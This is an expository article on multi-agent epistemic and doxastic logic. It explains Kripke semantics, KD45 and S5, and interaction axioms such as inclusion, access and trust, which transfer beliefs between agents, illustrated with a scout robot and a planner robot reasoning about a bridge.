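# Axioms that transfer beliefs between agents, and the risks of unchecked belief sharing

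## How modal logic represents the beliefs of several agents

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief, though some authors keep the word "epistemic" for knowledge and call the logic of belief "doxastic". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the modern subject began with Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) supplied the possible-worlds semantics on which most later work rests. Philosophers tended to consider one agent at a time. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) moved the emphasis to groups, because in a negotiation or a computer network an agent has to take account of what the others know. For example, the seller of a car must consider what the buyer knows about its value, and the buyer must consider what the seller knows about the buyer's knowledge.

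When there are several agents, a logician must consider whether one agent's belief should become another's. Suppose a scout believes that a bridge is open, and a planner knows that the scout believes it. The standard logics leave open whether the planner believes it too. A logician can settle the matter by adding an interaction axiom, a principle that links one agent's beliefs to another's. People who build systems of communicating machines face much the same choice.

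An agent in these logics need not be a person. Fagin and colleagues include communicating robots among their agents and find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires and message buffers. Ascribing a belief to a robot, in this sense, means describing which states of affairs are possible given its information.

### Three worlds and a bridge

The formal language uses letters such as p for plain facts and combines them with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then"). It also has an operator B_i for each agent i. B_i φ means "agent i believes φ", where φ can be any formula. Similarly, K_i φ means "agent i knows φ".

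Hintikka's idea was to explain belief through possibilities. An agent's information rules out some ways the world might be and leaves others standing, and the agent believes whatever holds in all those left standing. A small example makes this concrete. A planning robot, i, chooses routes, and a scouting robot, j, inspects them. Let p stand for "the bridge is open". The scout crossed the bridge in the morning and found it open. Heavy rain has fallen since. The planner has a weather feed and allows for the chance that a flood has closed the bridge, while the scout does not. Three possible worlds are enough:

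| World | The bridge | Worlds the scout j considers possible there | Worlds the planner i considers possible there |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | open (p) | w1 | w1, w2 |
| w2 | closed (¬p) | w1 | w1, w2 |
| w3 | closed (¬p) | w3 | w1, w2 |

In w2 the flood has closed the bridge and the scout has not noticed. In w3 the scout has gone back and seen the barrier, but the planner has not heard about this and does not consider the possibility. The actual world is w2.

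The last two columns give each agent's accessibility relation, R_j for the scout and R_i for the planner. One writes w R_i v when agent i, in world w, considers v possible, and it helps to picture an arrow from w to v. Worlds, one relation per agent, and a record of which letters are true where: together these make up a Kripke model, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke. Truth for belief formulas then follows a single rule:

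B_i φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that w R_i v.

At w2, the scout considers only w1 possible. Since p is true at w1, B_j p is true at w2, so the scout wrongly believes that the bridge is open. The planner considers both w1 and w2 possible at w2. Since p is true at w1 and false at w2, the planner believes neither p nor ¬p.

The rule also applies when φ is itself about belief. B_i B_j p, "the planner believes that the scout believes the bridge is open", is true if B_j p is true at every world the planner considers possible. At both w1 and w2, the scout considers only w1 possible, so B_j p holds. Hence B_i B_j p is true at w2. The planner has a correct belief about the scout's belief but no belief either way about the bridge. The scout also has a belief about what the planner believes. At w1, the only world the scout considers possible, the planner still considers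 w2 possible and so does not believe p. The scout therefore believes that the planner does not believe the bridge is open, written B_j ¬B_i p.

A world in these models fixes what the agents believe as well as the facts. Worlds w2 and w3 agree about the bridge but must be kept separate, because the scout believes p in w2 and ¬p in w3. At w3 the planner still believes that the scout believes p, but there the belief is false. Fagin and colleagues give a similar example in a three-state model of the weather in San Francisco. It is sunny in two of the states, but the first agent knows this in only one of them.

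### Axioms for belief and axioms for knowledge

The truth rule alone makes very few principles true, so logicians add axioms to obtain stronger notions of belief and knowledge. The standard sets of axioms are KD45 for belief and S5 for knowledge. The letters and numbers are historical labels for the axioms. The formulas below use B_i for belief, which can be replaced with K_i for knowledge.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Condition on R_i | Package |
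|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | B_i(φ → ψ) → (B_i φ → B_i ψ) | An agent that believes an implication and its "if" part believes the "then" part | none | both |
| D | B_i φ → ¬B_i ¬φ | An agent never believes both a claim and its negation | serial: every world has an arrow to some world | KD45 |
| T | B_i φ → φ | Whatever the agent believes is true | reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself | S5 |
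| 4 | B_i φ → B_i B_i φ | An agent believes that it believes what it believes | transitive: if w R_i v and v R_i u, then w R_i u | both |
| 5 | ¬B_i φ → B_i ¬B_i φ | An agent believes that it lacks the beliefs it lacks | Euclidean: if w R_i v and w R_i u, then v R_i u | both |

Both packages also contain ordinary propositional logic and two rules of inference. Modus ponens lets us infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ. Necessitation lets us infer B_i φ from any theorem φ, so every agent believes every theorem. S5 does not need D as a separate axiom, since a relation that links each world to itself is serial.

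Axiom T separates knowledge from belief by requiring that whatever an agent knows is true. Beliefs can be false, so logicians replace T with the weaker axiom D when they model belief, as *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) explains. At w2, the scout's belief that the bridge is open is consistent, so D holds, but the bridge is closed, so T fails. Adding the missing arrow from w2 to itself would make T hold there, but the Euclidean condition would then require an arrow from w1 to w2 as well. The scout would no longer believe p in either world, and would be unsure instead of wrong. An agent in S5 can be ignorant but never wrong, so tracing an error from one agent to another requires a logic of belief.

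Axioms 4 and 5, the introspection axioms, are idealisations, and are more controversial for knowledge than for belief. *Epistemic Logic*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's course *Logic 2*, gives an argument against 5 that applies well to the scout. An agent with misleading evidence may well think it knows a claim that is false. Because the claim is false, the agent does not know it, and it does not know that it does not know it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also call negative introspection, the principle behind 5, the most debatable of the S5 axioms, though they defend S5 as a useful idealisation in distributed computing and economics. The argument from misleading evidence does not count against 5 for belief, since an agent can be wrong about the bridge without being wrong about what it believes. Many logicians accept both introspection axioms for belief.

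Together, K and necessitation imply that an agent believes every theorem and every logical consequence of its beliefs, however long the proof. This further idealisation is called logical omniscience. It applies to every later result that rests on these operators, so B_i φ is best read as "φ follows from what i believes", whether or not i has worked it out.

### Schemas and frame conditions

The φ in an axiom is a placeholder for a formula. T is a schema, a pattern that yields a separate formula for each φ, and adopting T means adopting all of those formulas. φ can be a plain fact or a statement about beliefs, including another agent's.

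An axiom schema can hold for ordinary facts but fail for beliefs about beliefs, as T does for the planner. Substituting p for φ gives the instance B_i p → p, which is true at all three worlds because the planner does not believe p at any of them. Substituting B_j p gives B_i B_j p → B_j p, which fails at w3, where the planner believes that the scout believes the bridge is open, but the scout does not believe it. The planner therefore does not satisfy T, which requires every instance to be true.

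The conditions on R_i in the last columns of the table are conditions on frames. A frame is a model without the record of which letters are true where, so it consists of only the worlds and the arrows. A formula is valid on a frame if it is true at every world under every assignment of truth values to the letters. An axiom corresponds to a frame condition when all its instances are valid on exactly those frames that meet the condition. For T the condition is reflexivity, and the proof is short enough to give in full.

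Suppose every world has an arrow to itself and B_i φ is true at w. Then φ is true at every world that w points to, including w itself, so T holds.

Conversely, suppose some world w has no arrow to itself, and let p be true at exactly the worlds w points to. Then B_i p is true at w by the truth rule, but p is false at w, so an instance of T fails. In the bridge model, for example, the scout's only arrow from w2 leads to w1, and p is true only at w1.

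Correspondence lets us translate between principles about belief and conditions on arrows, so we can find out what an axiom assumes by checking which arrows it forces or forbids. The relations in the bridge model meet all the conditions for KD45. Each agent has at least one arrow from every world, and its arrows from any world lead into a group of worlds that all point to each other and to nothing outside the group.

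In any KD45 model, a world that an agent considers possible has an arrow to itself, because using an arrow from w to v as both premises of the Euclidean condition gives v R_i v. T therefore holds at all the worlds the agent considers possible, even if it fails at the actual one. So B_i(B_i φ → φ) is a theorem of KD45, which means each agent believes that its own belief in any given φ is correct.

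### One copy of the axioms for each agent

An agent takes its own beliefs to be right but need not assume that another agent's are. At w2, the planner considers w2 itself possible, and there the scout believes p although p is false. B_i(B_j p → p) is therefore false at w2.

The standard systems work this way in general. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues state the axioms "for all agents", and each axiom in the table mentions a single agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a logic for n agents as "n copies of a certain modal logic". The copies do interact to some extent. Because D for the scout is an axiom, necessitation gives B_i(B_j φ → ¬B_j ¬φ), so the planner believes that the scout's beliefs are consistent. But this belief is about how the scout reasons, so the planner learns nothing from it about the bridge.

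If i knows that j knows φ, then i knows φ, because T holds for j (Hintikka's transmissibility principle). Belief lacks T, and the corresponding formula, B_i B_j p → B_i p, cannot be derived from the KD45 axioms. Every theorem of KD45 is true at every world of every model whose relations are serial, transitive and Euclidean. The bridge model is such a model, but at w2 B_i B_j p is true and B_i p is false, so the formula is false there. B_j p → B_i p is also false at w2, so it is not a theorem either. Deriving the planner's belief from the scout's therefore requires an additional principle.

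Some richer logics have operators for groups, including one for distributed knowledge, which is whatever a group's members could work out by pooling what they know. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob does not love Carol. Together they have distributed knowledge that Bob loves Susan, though neither knows it alone. The operator attributes this knowledge to the group, and no axiom transfers it to the individual members. To compute distributed knowledge, one keeps only the arrows that all members share. This method is not safe for belief. At w2 the scout and the planner share only the arrow to w1, so their pooled belief is that the bridge is open, which preserves the scout's error and discards the planner's justified doubt. At w3 they share no arrows, so the truth rule makes every formula a pooled belief, including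 contradictions.

A transfer principle ties one agent's arrows to another's. Schwarz, in the slides for *Logic 2*, pairs constraints of this kind with schemas that link the corresponding operators, just as reflexivity pairs with T. Axioms that look reasonable individually can have drastic effects together, even with only one agent. Suppose an agent's knowledge obeys 5, its belief obeys D, it believes whatever it knows, and whatever it believes, it believes that it knows. If B_i φ holds, the last principle gives B_i K_i φ, and D turns this into ¬B_i ¬K_i φ. Since the agent believes whatever it knows, ¬K_i ¬K_i φ follows, and 5 then yields K_i φ. Belief is now equivalent to knowledge, and if knowledge obeys T, the agent cannot hold a false belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann stated this collapse in 1986, and Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that dropping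 any one of the four principles prevents it.

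## The main transfer axioms and what each one assumes

The most direct way to give the planner the scout's belief is to add an axiom that does exactly that. With j as the source and i as the receiver, the inclusion axiom is the schema

B_j φ → B_i φ.

The receiver believes everything the source believes. The matching frame condition is R_i ⊆ R_j, which means that every arrow of the receiver i is also an arrow of the source j. The receiver can have more beliefs with fewer arrows because the fewer worlds an agent considers possible, the more will hold in all of them.

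For the first half of the proof, suppose that R_i ⊆ R_j and that B_j φ is true at w. Then φ is true at every world j considers possible at w. The worlds i considers possible at w are among these, so B_i φ is also true at w.

Conversely, suppose the condition fails. Then at some world w, agent i considers a world v possible and j does not. Let p be false at v and true everywhere else. Then B_j p is true at w, because none of j's arrows from w lead to v, but B_i p is false at w, because one of i's arrows from w does. So this instance of inclusion fails at w.

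This is why inclusion fails at w2 in the bridge model, where the planner considers w2 itself possible and the scout does not.

### Finding out and agreeing

Inclusion combines two steps. The planner has to find out what the scout believes and then agree with it. The access axiom, B_j φ → B_i B_j φ, makes the receiver i aware of each of the source j's beliefs. The trust axiom, B_i B_j φ → B_i φ, makes the receiver believe whatever it thinks the source believes. Together, the two axioms imply inclusion, B_j φ → B_i φ.

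The frame conditions for these axioms involve two-arrow paths. R_i∘R_j relates w to v when an R_i arrow leads from w to some world u and an R_j arrow leads from u to v. The table also includes an assumption about the source's reliability.

| Axiom | In symbols | Condition on the arrows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | B_j φ → B_i φ | R_i ⊆ R_j | The receiver shares every belief of the source |
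| Access | B_j φ → B_i B_j φ | R_i∘R_j ⊆ R_j | The receiver is aware of every belief of the source |
| Trust | B_i B_j φ → B_i φ | R_i ⊆ R_i∘R_j | The receiver agrees with every belief it ascribes to the source |
| No mistakes | B_i(B_j φ → φ) | if w R_i v, then v R_j v | The receiver believes that the source is never wrong |

Making p false at a single world proves all of them. For trust, B_i B_j φ is true at w when φ holds at every world reachable from w by an R_i arrow followed by an R_j arrow. If these worlds include every world that i considers possible at w, B_i φ follows. If they leave out some world v that i considers possible at w, making p false only at v makes B_i B_j p true and B_i p false at w.

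In the bridge model, access holds at w1 and w2. It fails at w3, where the scout has seen the barrier and the planner has not heard. Trust fails at all three worlds because the planner always considers w2 possible, but a planner's arrow followed by a scout's arrow leads only to w1.

Trust fails everywhere or nowhere in this model because the planner's arrows are the same at every world. The axiom constrains only the receiver's picture of the source. If we remove the planner's arrows to w2, so that it considers only w1 possible, the trust axiom holds. At w2, the planner and the scout then both wrongly believe that the bridge is open. At w3, the planner still believes this, although the scout does not.

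Another repair leaves the planner's arrows unchanged and makes the scout consider both w1 and w2 possible at each of those worlds. The planner then no longer thinks that the scout believes p. The trust axiom holds, and the planner keeps its doubt about the bridge. So a receiver can satisfy the axiom by adopting the source's belief or by thinking that the source has the same doubts.

In KD45, access is a strong assumption about communication. Suppose the scout does not believe φ. By axiom 5, the scout believes that it does not believe φ, so by access B_i B_j ¬B_j φ. In KD45, an agent that believes it lacks a belief does lack it, and by necessitation the planner believes this of the scout. Hence B_i ¬B_j φ. The planner therefore has a complete and correct view of what the scout believes and does not believe. A radio link that carries only some of the scout's reports, or carries them late, does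 not provide this.

### Knowledge needs no trust axiom

When the operators stand for knowledge, the counterpart of the trust axiom is Hintikka's transmissibility principle, K_i K_j φ → K_i φ. It takes three steps to derive:

1. K_j φ → φ is axiom T for j.
2. K_i(K_j φ → φ) follows by necessitation.
3. K_i K_j φ → K_i φ follows by axiom K for i.

*Epistemic Logic*, a lecture page on Steve Watson's website, presents Hintikka's system with transmissibility as a separate axiom alongside T, but the derivation makes that axiom redundant. The same result holds on frames. If R_j is reflexive, any R_i step from w to v can be followed by the R_j step from v to itself, so R_i ⊆ R_i∘R_j.

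The derivation fails for belief at its first line because B_j φ → φ is not a theorem of KD45. The conclusion is also false at w2 in the bridge model.

Knowledge transmits so easily because the premise already contains the conclusion. The planner can know that the scout knows the bridge is open only if it can rule out every world in which the bridge is closed. A planner that has only heard the scout's report cannot do this unless it can also rule out that the scout is wrong. Someone who models a network of machines with K operators, and reads K_j φ as "j has φ in its database", has therefore already assumed that the databases can be trusted.

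The truth axiom also links agents in a few other ways. Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan, in *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that K_i φ → ¬K_j ¬φ is valid in S5, so if one agent knows something, no other agent can know the opposite. The corresponding formula for belief is not valid, since two agents can hold opposite beliefs without either being inconsistent.

A group of papers on quantum mechanics replaces the truth axiom of S5 (axiom T) with trust between agents. *Inadequacy of Modal Logic in Quantum Settings* (2018) does this for the Frauchiger–Renner thought experiment, in which agents reason about the outcomes of one another's quantum measurements. Its trust relation holds between some pairs of agents and not others. If Alice does not trust Charlie, she may know that Charlie knows φ without knowing φ herself. She might think that Charlie is wrong, or that his experience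 does not apply to her, as can happen with the outcomes of quantum measurements. The paper also uses trust to describe how an agent's memories persist over time.

*Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories* (2021) says that agent i trusts agent j if and only if K_i K_j φ → K_i φ holds for all statements φ. *Wigner and friends, a map is not the territory!* (2023) introduces the same relation as "an alternative to a fundamental truth" and extends it to groups of agents. These papers keep the letter K, the usual symbol for knowledge. But without axiom T (K_i φ → φ), an agent can "know" something false, so K behaves like belief, and the trust axiom has to be assumed rather than derived. It also matters that the papers state the axiom for every φ.

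### Unlimited trust and infallibility

In KD45, the trust axiom implies B_i(B_j φ → φ) for every φ, which means that agent i believes agent j never makes mistakes. The axiom looks weaker than that, because we rely on doctors and timetables while allowing that they are sometimes wrong.

The derivation starts from a fact about the source alone, the KD45 theorem B_j(B_j φ → φ). The previous section read this off the arrows, but it also has a direct proof. Either j believes φ or it does not. If it does, then it believes the weaker claim B_j φ → φ, since any implication follows from its "then" part. If it does not, axiom 5 gives B_j ¬B_j φ, and B_j φ → φ follows again, because its "if" part is false. The rest takes three steps:

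1. B_i B_j(B_j φ → φ) follows by necessitation.
2. B_i B_j(B_j φ → φ) → B_i(B_j φ → φ) is an instance of the trust axiom, with the formula B_j φ → φ in the place of φ.
3. B_i(B_j φ → φ) follows by modus ponens.

The source is confident that it makes no mistakes. The receiver knows this and adopts everything the source believes, so it also becomes confident that the source makes no mistakes.

The same result follows from the arrows. If i considers v possible, then by the trust condition some world u has an R_j arrow to v. In a KD45 frame, any world at the end of an R_j arrow also has an R_j arrow to itself. So v R_j v, which is the condition for no mistakes.

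Conversely, applying axiom K for i to B_i(B_j φ → φ) yields B_i B_j φ → B_i φ, which is trust. In KD45, then, trusting a source without limit is equivalent to believing it infallible. The scout can still be wrong, as it is at w2, but a trusting planner can never think "the scout believes that the bridge is open, but it may be closed".

In KD45, inclusion is equivalent to access and trust together. It implies trust because applying it to the theorem B_j(B_j φ → φ) gives B_i(B_j φ → φ). It implies access because, by axiom 4, a source that believes φ also believes B_j φ, and inclusion passes that second belief to the receiver. Anyone who adopts inclusion for a pair of agents therefore assumes that the receiver has a complete view of the source's beliefs and takes the source to be infallible.

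One might blame the result on the idealised source. The theorem about j's confidence uses only axiom 5 for j, K and necessitation, and the derivation fails without axiom 5. If the source allows that some of its own beliefs may be false, the receiver can trust it without limit and need not think it infallible. This solves the problem, but it rejects a principle that many logicians accept for belief, and it changes the assumptions about the source to fix a problem about the receiver.

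The other possible source of the problem is the schema. The second step substitutes a formula about j's beliefs for φ, and a modeller could block the derivation by limiting the trust axiom to plain facts such as p. But the limited axiom is surprisingly weak. Suppose the planner considers exactly two worlds possible. In one, the bridge is open and the scout believes it is closed. In the other, the bridge is closed and the scout believes it is open. The planner is then certain that the scout is wrong about the bridge. Yet it satisfies the limited axiom, because it does not know which of the two the scout believes and so has no belief about the bridge to adopt.

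A planner of this kind hardly trusts the scout, because if it learned that the scout believed the bridge was open, it would conclude that the bridge was closed. So the full schema requires more than we usually mean by trust, and the version for plain facts requires less. An assumption such as B_i(B_j p → p), for chosen facts p, comes closer to the usual meaning. It specifies the facts on which the receiver takes the source to be right, and axiom K then gives the transfer for those facts only.

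### From no sharing to identical knowledge

Inclusion, access and trust are three of many patterns. In *A Spectrum of Modes of Knowledge Sharing between Agents*, Lomuscio and Ryan (1999) systematically studied the short ones for two agents whose knowledge obeys S5. Their spectrum runs from S5 with no added axiom, where there is no special connection between what the two agents know, to K_i φ ↔ K_j φ, which gives both agents the same knowledge. Cheng (2016) works through their results in lecture slides of the same title.

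Their axioms are implications between formulas with one or two operators in front of p. The operators are K_i, K_j, M_i and M_j, where M_i p is short for ¬K_i ¬p and means that agent i considers p possible. Adding an axiom to S5 gives a proper extension if S5 does not already prove it.

| Form of the axiom | Number | After discounting a swap of the two agents | Already theorems of S5 | Giving proper extensions |
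|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator → one operator | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| One operator → two operators | 64 | 32 | 14 | 18 |
| Two operators → two operators | 256 | 128, of which 64 reduce to shorter forms | 26 | 38 |

Cheng also gives the number of extensions in the top row as five. The figures agree if the five are distinct logics, with those that differ only by swapping the agents counted separately. Two of them are inclusion, one in each direction. In two more, M_i p → K_i p or its counterpart for j holds, so that agent knows whatever it considers possible and therefore knows every truth. In the fifth, both agents know every truth. Lomuscio and Ryan consider inclusion the most important of the five.

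The longer axioms include some more modest kinds of sharing. K_i p → M_i K_j p, which Cheng describes as a kind of prudence, means that an agent who knows something always considers it possible that the other knows it too. Access, K_j p → K_i K_j p, is also one of the longer axioms. In S5 it is equivalent to inclusion. Access implies inclusion by the truth axiom, which takes K_i K_j p to K_i p, and inclusion implies access by positive introspection.

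The survey doesn't list trust as an extension because S5 already proves it. It covers the ways agents can share information when none of them is ever mistaken. Finding out what another agent believes is separate from agreeing with it only in a logic that allows false beliefs, and an error is passed on or stopped between those two steps.

Lomuscio and Ryan proved completeness for all but two of the extensions, which means that every formula valid on the frames that meet the matching condition can be derived from the axioms. They found the frame condition for each of the other two, K_i M_j p → M_i K_j p and K_i M_j p → M_j K_i p, but only conjectured completeness. Cheng's slides repeat both conjectures and cite no later proof.

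The conjecture about K_i M_j p → M_i K_j p is true and has a fairly short proof. The axiom is equivalent to the claim that i always considers it possible that j knows whether p. Its frame condition seems stronger because it requires i always to consider possible some single world where j knows everything, meaning that j's only arrow from that world leads back to it.

The axiom implies that, for any finite number of facts, i must consider it possible that j knows the answer to all of them. With two facts, p and q, the proof is by contradiction. If i could rule out that j knows both answers, then in every world i considers possible, j would leave open at least two of the four combinations of p and q. The statement φ says that the actual combination is the first, in some fixed order, of those j leaves open. Because j leaves open that combination and at least one other, j doesn't know whether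 φ is true in any of these worlds. But the axiom also applies to φ, so i must consider it possible that j does know, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning works for any finite number of facts.

This result is enough for the usual completeness proof, which builds a canonical model, a construction that van Ditmarsch and colleagues trace to Makinson's work in 1966. Each world in the model is a consistent set of formulas to which no other formula can be added without making it inconsistent. An inconsistency can involve only finitely many formulas, so the finite result guarantees that i considers possible some world where j knows the answer to every question the language can express. j has no arrow from such a world to any other. The canonical model therefore meets the frame condition, and the logic is complete.

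The frame condition for K_i M_j p → M_j K_i p is that in every connected part of the frame one of the two agents knows everything. The argument above does not carry over directly, because either agent may satisfy this condition.

### Where inclusion holds in practice

Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan give two situations in which inclusion is a natural assumption. In the first, a central librarian keeps all the knowledge of a distributed system, and the other agents rely on the librarian for it. If i is the librarian, K_j φ → K_i φ holds for every other agent j. In the second, agents form a chain of command, in which each agent has a higher security clearance and access to a larger set of information sources than the one below. Here K_j φ → K_i φ holds whenever i ranks above j, so each agent knows at least as much as those below it.

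Cheng's slides add a third case, in which agents run the same program on the same data but have different amounts of computing power. The more powerful agent then knows everything the weaker one knows. The logic cannot represent how this happens, because it already assumes that both agents know every consequence of what they know.

The agents in the chain of command do not need to exchange messages, because the senior officer can see the junior officer's sources herself. Inclusion describes how two bodies of knowledge are related, but the formula alone does not show whether the receiver copied from the source agent or drew on the same evidence. That difference is important to anyone who wants to trace an error.

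The chain of command is not a good example for belief, because extra sources can reveal that the junior is wrong. When the junior has knowledge, extra sources can only rule out further possibilities, so everything the junior knows survives. Suppose the planner receives everything the scout has recorded and also has a water gauge at the bridge. Because of the gauge, the planner believes the bridge is closed, while the scout believes it is open. Inclusion would force the planner to keep the scout's mistake despite having strictly more information.

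A librarian that stores and believes whatever the other agents deposit satisfies inclusion for belief, but it also adopts all their errors. If two agents deposit contradictory beliefs, the librarian cannot satisfy the axiom for both and remain consistent.

### Broadcast systems

In these examples the modeller chooses to add inclusion. An interaction axiom can also follow from how a system is built. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* starts from a description of the machines. Each agent has a local state, which contains all the information available to it, such as the values of its variables and the messages it has received. A global state consists of every agent's local state and a state of the environment. An agent's arrows connect global states in which its local state is the same, because it cannot distinguish them. The resulting logic is always at least S5.

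In a hypercube system, the environment has only one state, and every combination of the agents' local states is possible. An agent's own state therefore gives it no information about another agent's. For example, a card game is a hypercube, ignoring the undealt cards, if each player receives twelve cards from their own deck and sees only that hand. If the players draw from a shared deck, it is not a hypercube, because a player who holds the ace of spades knows that no one else has it.

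This independence produces an axiom that S5 does not contain. For two agents it is equivalent to a principle first stated by Catach in 1988:

M_i K_j p → K_j M_i p.

If i considers it possible that j knows p, then j knows that i considers p possible. This holds in a hypercube because every combination of the agents' local states occurs. Suppose that at the actual world i considers possible a world u where j knows p, and let v be any world that j considers possible at the actual world. Some world x combines i's local state from v with j's local state from u. Agent j cannot distinguish x from u, so p is true at x. Agent i cannot distinguish x from v, so at v, i considers p possible. This is true for every v that j considers possible, so j knows that i considers p possible.

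For n agents, the corresponding axiom is WD, named after the frame property it matches, "weakly directed". Roughly, if we pick for each agent a state of knowledge that at least one agent at the actual world considers possible, then all these states can occur together in one world. Adding WD to S5 gives the logic S5WD_n. Lomuscio and colleagues prove that this logic is complete for hypercubes and decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any formula is a theorem. A formula φ that is not a theorem has a countermodel with at most 2^|φ| worlds, where |φ| is its length, so a finite search is enough.

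Hypercubes describe agents that have not yet communicated. The main result of the paper is that communication need not destroy the agents' independence. If they begin in a hypercube, act in step with one another, remember everything they have observed, and communicate only by broadcasting to everyone at once, then S5WD_n is also the exact logic of their knowledge at every later time. Messages on a shared bus, entries on a shared blackboard and remarks in a face-to-face conversation all count as broadcasts.

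Intuitively, everyone learns the same thing about the speaker from a broadcast. If a player announces that she holds an ace, all the players rule out her having a hand without one, and they all know that the others have done so. Every combination of the hands they haven't ruled out is still possible.

WD describes how little agents can work out about each other's private states, and it transfers no belief between them. In a hypercube where each agent has at least two possible local states, inclusion fails in both directions. Now suppose the scout knows whether the bridge is open and reports it to the planner over a private channel, while a third robot knows about the report but not its content. The third robot considers it possible that the scout saw an open bridge, and also possible that the planner heard it was closed, but these two states cannot occur together, so WD fails. The planner's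 state now depends on the scout's, and as long as the scout reports truthfully, the planner knows whatever the scout knows about the bridge.

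## What unrestricted transfer forces agents to believe

In KD45 without interaction axioms, each agent's beliefs place no constraint on what the others believe. Lehrer and Samet (2024) prove a strong version of this in *Interpersonal Independence of Knowledge and Belief*. They define a description of agent i's beliefs as any sentence that combines formulas beginning with B_i using "not", "and", "or" and "if". No description of one agent's beliefs implies a description of another's, unless the first is a contradiction or the second is a theorem.

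Any consistent beliefs for i can occur together with any consistent beliefs for j. Take a world u in one model where i has the first set of beliefs, and a world v in another where j has the second. Put the two models side by side and add a new world, with i's arrows from it leading wherever they lead from u and j's leading wherever they lead from v. All the relations remain serial, transitive and Euclidean, and at the new world i believes exactly what it believes at u and j exactly what it believes at v. The construction fails for knowledge, because the new world would need an arrow to itself. Lehrer and Samet show that knowledge still has a weaker independence, in that no non-trivial description of what one agent knows is equivalent to a description of what another knows.

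Inclusion, B_j φ → B_i φ for every φ, ends both kinds of independence.

### Consequences of inclusion

Suppose the planner i has two sources, the scout j and a second scout k, and inclusion holds for both.

1. B_j φ → B_i φ is inclusion for j.
2. B_k ¬φ → B_i ¬φ is inclusion for k.
3. ¬(B_i φ ∧ B_i ¬φ) follows from axiom D for i.
4. ¬(B_j φ ∧ B_k ¬φ) follows from these three.

The scouts can therefore never disagree about anything, even if they have never met. An assumption that seemed to be only about the planner also restricts the scouts. If a modeller adds the observation that the scouts disagree, the theory becomes inconsistent and every formula follows from it.

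Agreement between each pair of sources is not enough either. Suppose one scout believes p, another believes p → q and a third believes ¬q. No two of them contradict each other, but a planner that adopted all three beliefs would believe both q and ¬q, so inclusion rules this case out too.

Since inclusion implies access, the receiver is also always right about what the source believes and does not believe, as the previous section showed. Hence B_i B_j φ ↔ B_j φ holds, which makes a description of i's beliefs equivalent to a description of j's. Lehrer and Samet's theorem rules out such equivalences, even for knowledge, when there is no interaction axiom.

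More surprisingly, any opinion the source has about what the receiver believes is correct, though it may have none. By inclusion, B_j B_i ψ implies B_i B_i ψ. In KD45 an agent that believes it has a belief does have it, since otherwise axiom 5 would give B_i ¬B_i ψ, and axiom D rules out believing both B_i ψ and ¬B_i ψ. So B_j B_i ψ → B_i ψ. A similar argument with axiom 4 shows that B_j ¬B_i ψ → ¬B_i ψ. Yet a scout that left base in the morning could easily have an outdated view of what the planner believes, because the planner has been reading the weather feed ever since.

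The source can't think that the receiver has missed anything. Suppose B_j(p ∧ ¬B_i p), "the scout believes that the bridge is open and that the planner does not believe it". Inclusion gives B_i(p ∧ ¬B_i p), so B_i p and B_i ¬B_i p both hold. Axiom 4 turns B_i p into B_i B_i p, and axiom D rules out holding B_i B_i p together with B_i ¬B_i p. The formula p ∧ ¬B_i p is called a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. It can be true, and agents whose beliefs don't transfer to i can believe it, but i cannot.

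The source must believe that the receiver already agrees with it. Necessitation turns inclusion into B_j(B_j p → B_i p). Since B_j p implies B_j B_j p, B_j p also implies B_j B_i p. A scout with this belief would never have a reason to send a report. In the original bridge model, the scout believes the Moore sentence at both w1 and w2, which is when a report would be useful.

Making inclusion true in that model by changing the planner requires giving it the scout's arrows, because the scout has only one arrow from each world and the planner needs at least one. At w2, the planner then loses its justified doubt about the bridge. At w3, it believes that the bridge is closed as soon as the scout sees the barrier, without any message between them. The weather feed makes no difference in any world.

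If inclusion holds in both directions, R_i and R_j are the same relation, and the two agents have identical beliefs. Cheng calls the corresponding principle for knowledge "total sharing". In the bridge model, inclusion in one direction is enough to make the agents' beliefs identical, because the scout has a definite belief on every question.

### What survives under trust alone

The trust axiom, B_i B_j φ → B_i φ, concerns only what the receiver thinks the source believes. The side-by-side construction still works when we add this axiom, because the trust condition at the new world depends on i's arrows from there and on what lies beyond them, all of which is unchanged from the model that contained u. So trust alone creates no link between the source's actual beliefs and the receiver's. Some consequences of inclusion disappear, and others hold only within what the receiver believes about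 the source.

| Under inclusion | Under trust alone |
|---|---|
| Two sources of one receiver never disagree | They can disagree, but the receiver believes that they do not |
| The receiver is right about what the source believes | The receiver can be wrong |
| The source is right about what the receiver believes | The source can be wrong |
| The source never believes "p, and i does not believe p" | The source can believe it, but the receiver never believes that the source does |
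| In both directions, the axiom makes the agents' beliefs identical | In both directions, the agents can still hold opposite beliefs |

The entry about disagreement follows from the result that a trusting receiver believes its source is infallible. From B_i(B_j φ → φ) and B_i(B_k ¬φ → ¬φ) we get B_i ¬(B_j φ ∧ B_k ¬φ). The planner therefore believes that its scouts do not contradict each other, even when they do.

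For the last row, suppose the radio has failed. The planner considers only one world possible, in which the bridge is open and both robots believe it is open. The scout also considers only one world possible, in which the bridge is closed and both robots believe it is closed. Each trusts the other without limit and believes that the other agrees, but they disagree about the bridge.

### Limiting the rule to facts

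Several of the derivations substitute a formula about belief for φ. An obvious repair is to restrict the rule B_j φ → B_i φ to factual formulas, which contain no belief operators.

This does remove the receiver's perfect view of the source. If the scout has no opinion about the bridge, the factual rule requires nothing of the planner on that question, so the planner can believe that the bridge is open and wrongly think that the scout believes it too. The planner can also share the scout's belief that the bridge is open while thinking that the scout has no opinion. The source is no longer perfectly accurate about the receiver either, since a scout with no opinion about the bridge can be wrong about whether the planner has one.

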